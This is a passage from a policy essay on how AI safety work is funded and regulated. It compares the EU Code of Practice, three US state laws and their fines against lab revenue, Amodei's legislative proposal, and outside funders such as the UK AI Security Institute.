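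The EU code's written requirements are stricter. A signatory must keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art", explain each update in a change log, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A lab that removed an important safeguard would have to argue that its framework was still state-of-the-art. The labs employ many of the people who know what the state of the art is, so officials may find it hard to dispute that argument.

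### What the EU code says about resources

The EU's Code of Practice gives labs one way, among others, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

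The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for serious risks. These resources include staff, money, access to information and "computational resources". The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which leaves much to judgement.

The code is more specific about the teams that test models. They must have enough staff, enough time and "adequate compute budgets" that cover long tests, parallel tests and repeats. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. This would help with the hurried launches that David Robinson described at OpenAI.

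Before releasing a model, the lab must also report to the AI Office what access and resources its testers had. An official could compare the reports for two models and ask why testers had less compute for the newer one. The public would see only a summary, which might leave out these details.

The code also describes a structure that it presumes to be good enough, in which the executive who monitors serious risks is not also responsible for research or products. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety could not fill that role, but the company may have given the role to someone else or meet the requirement in another way.

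These duties do less for long-range research. The code requires labs to review whether their framework will suit the next 12 months and to describe the safeguards they plan to add in the next six. Superalignment was working on a four-year plan for systems that did not exist. Only the code's opening principles encourage labs to advance the science of safety, and they don't require labs to fund it.

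The AI Office has resource problems too, and urgent deadlines can evidently crowd out preventive work even among the officials who are supposed to protect it. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of this chapter warned that the office's staff always had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

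### The fines beside the labs' revenue

New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The last column of the table shows how long Anthropic took to earn the amount of each maximum fine, at its average rate from July to September 2026.

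| | Publish and follow a framework | Resource the work | Maximum fine | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No duty | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes | No duty | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, with a yearly audit | No duty, but auditors assess senior staff's power | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 23 |
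| EU code | Yes, for signatories | "Appropriate" resources, including compute | Under the AI Act, 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, earns $1 million in between 10 and 11 minutes.

The state fines are too small to change a lab's calculations much. If Anthropic had moved 1% of the $9.7 billion it spent on future models in the first half of 2026 away from safety, it would have freed $97 million, or 97 times the maximum fine for a first violation. Fines could add up if a lab committed several violations at once, but the bad publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit would probably do more harm to a company that uses safety as a selling point.

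The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The actual limit would be lower for now, because the EU uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic has been growing fast. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order a model's recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A recall may be the stronger threat because, like the shutdown of a nuclear reactor, it would cut off the owner's income.

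### Amodei's plan and the call for a third

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger legislation. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

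Evaluators working inside a lab would see how it does its work, which outsiders can't learn from reading the finished framework. The waiting period would give safety staff time that product managers couldn't take away. Because the rules would bind every lab they covered, they would also address Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. But a lab could meet all these requirements and still neglect research that would take five years, because the requirements focus on its current and next models.

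David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. He meant that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. This is a reasonable worry about paperwork and testing, since a large lab can spread the cost over far more revenue than a small one. It is less convincing about the waiting period, which would most affect the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But a leading lab might still welcome a rule that slowed everyone. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by exempting smaller companies, as the three states do, and by not letting labs choose their own evaluators. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make the plan wrong.

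In an older proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the article in May 2024, within days of Superalignment's closure. None of the four instruments contains such a percentage.

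A third would give Anthropic's safety researchers more than five times as much compute, going by the company's 6% estimate for July 2026. They might struggle to use it well at first. The main weakness is the definition, because "safety and ethical use" could include filters and other work that a lab needs to sell its products. A company could get much of the way to a third by relabelling that work. An auditor could check a percentage more easily than the word "appropriate", but only if the law also defined what counted towards it.

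### Money from outside the labs

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest public funders of this work, with an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. It employs its own researchers and gives grants to others through its Alignment Project. By February 2026 that fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research.

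The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has promised far more. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the dangers of AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, across several areas. It didn't set a minimum for alignment research. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so a bad year for the company could shrink the grants just as the company's own safety staff came under pressure.

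OpenAI's contribution to the British fund is safer in one respect, because once the company has paid, it can't take the money back to spend on a product, much as a reactor's owner can't spend a decommissioning trust on other things. But OpenAI can decide not to contribute again.

Outside researchers' main disadvantage is that they have less compute. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for future models roughly every 16 hours in the first half of 2026. A grant can pay for theory or experiments on small models, but not for repeatedly training a model as large as the labs' best. SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help a little. But even the planning depends on the legislature providing money, and the law doesn't reserve any of the chips for safety research.

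Outside researchers also depend on labs for access, and a lab that dislikes their findings can usually refuse to cooperate next time. The EU code limits this for testing. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. Researchers who want to retrain an unreleased model still need the lab's cooperation.

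The code's rule on testing before release also lets a lab go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early and could not appoint qualified ones. Charities and governments could make this exception harder to use by paying to train more evaluators.

Outside safety work can also give a lab a reason to do less of its own. A manager might argue that the lab needs fewer testers because the British institute already tests its models. America's Prevention Fund had a similar problem when Congress used it to pay for existing programmes. The EU code guards against this by requiring outside tests "in addition to" the lab's own, but it has no equivalent rule for alignment research. A lab could contribute a few million pounds to the Alignment Project and still let its own long-range team shrink.
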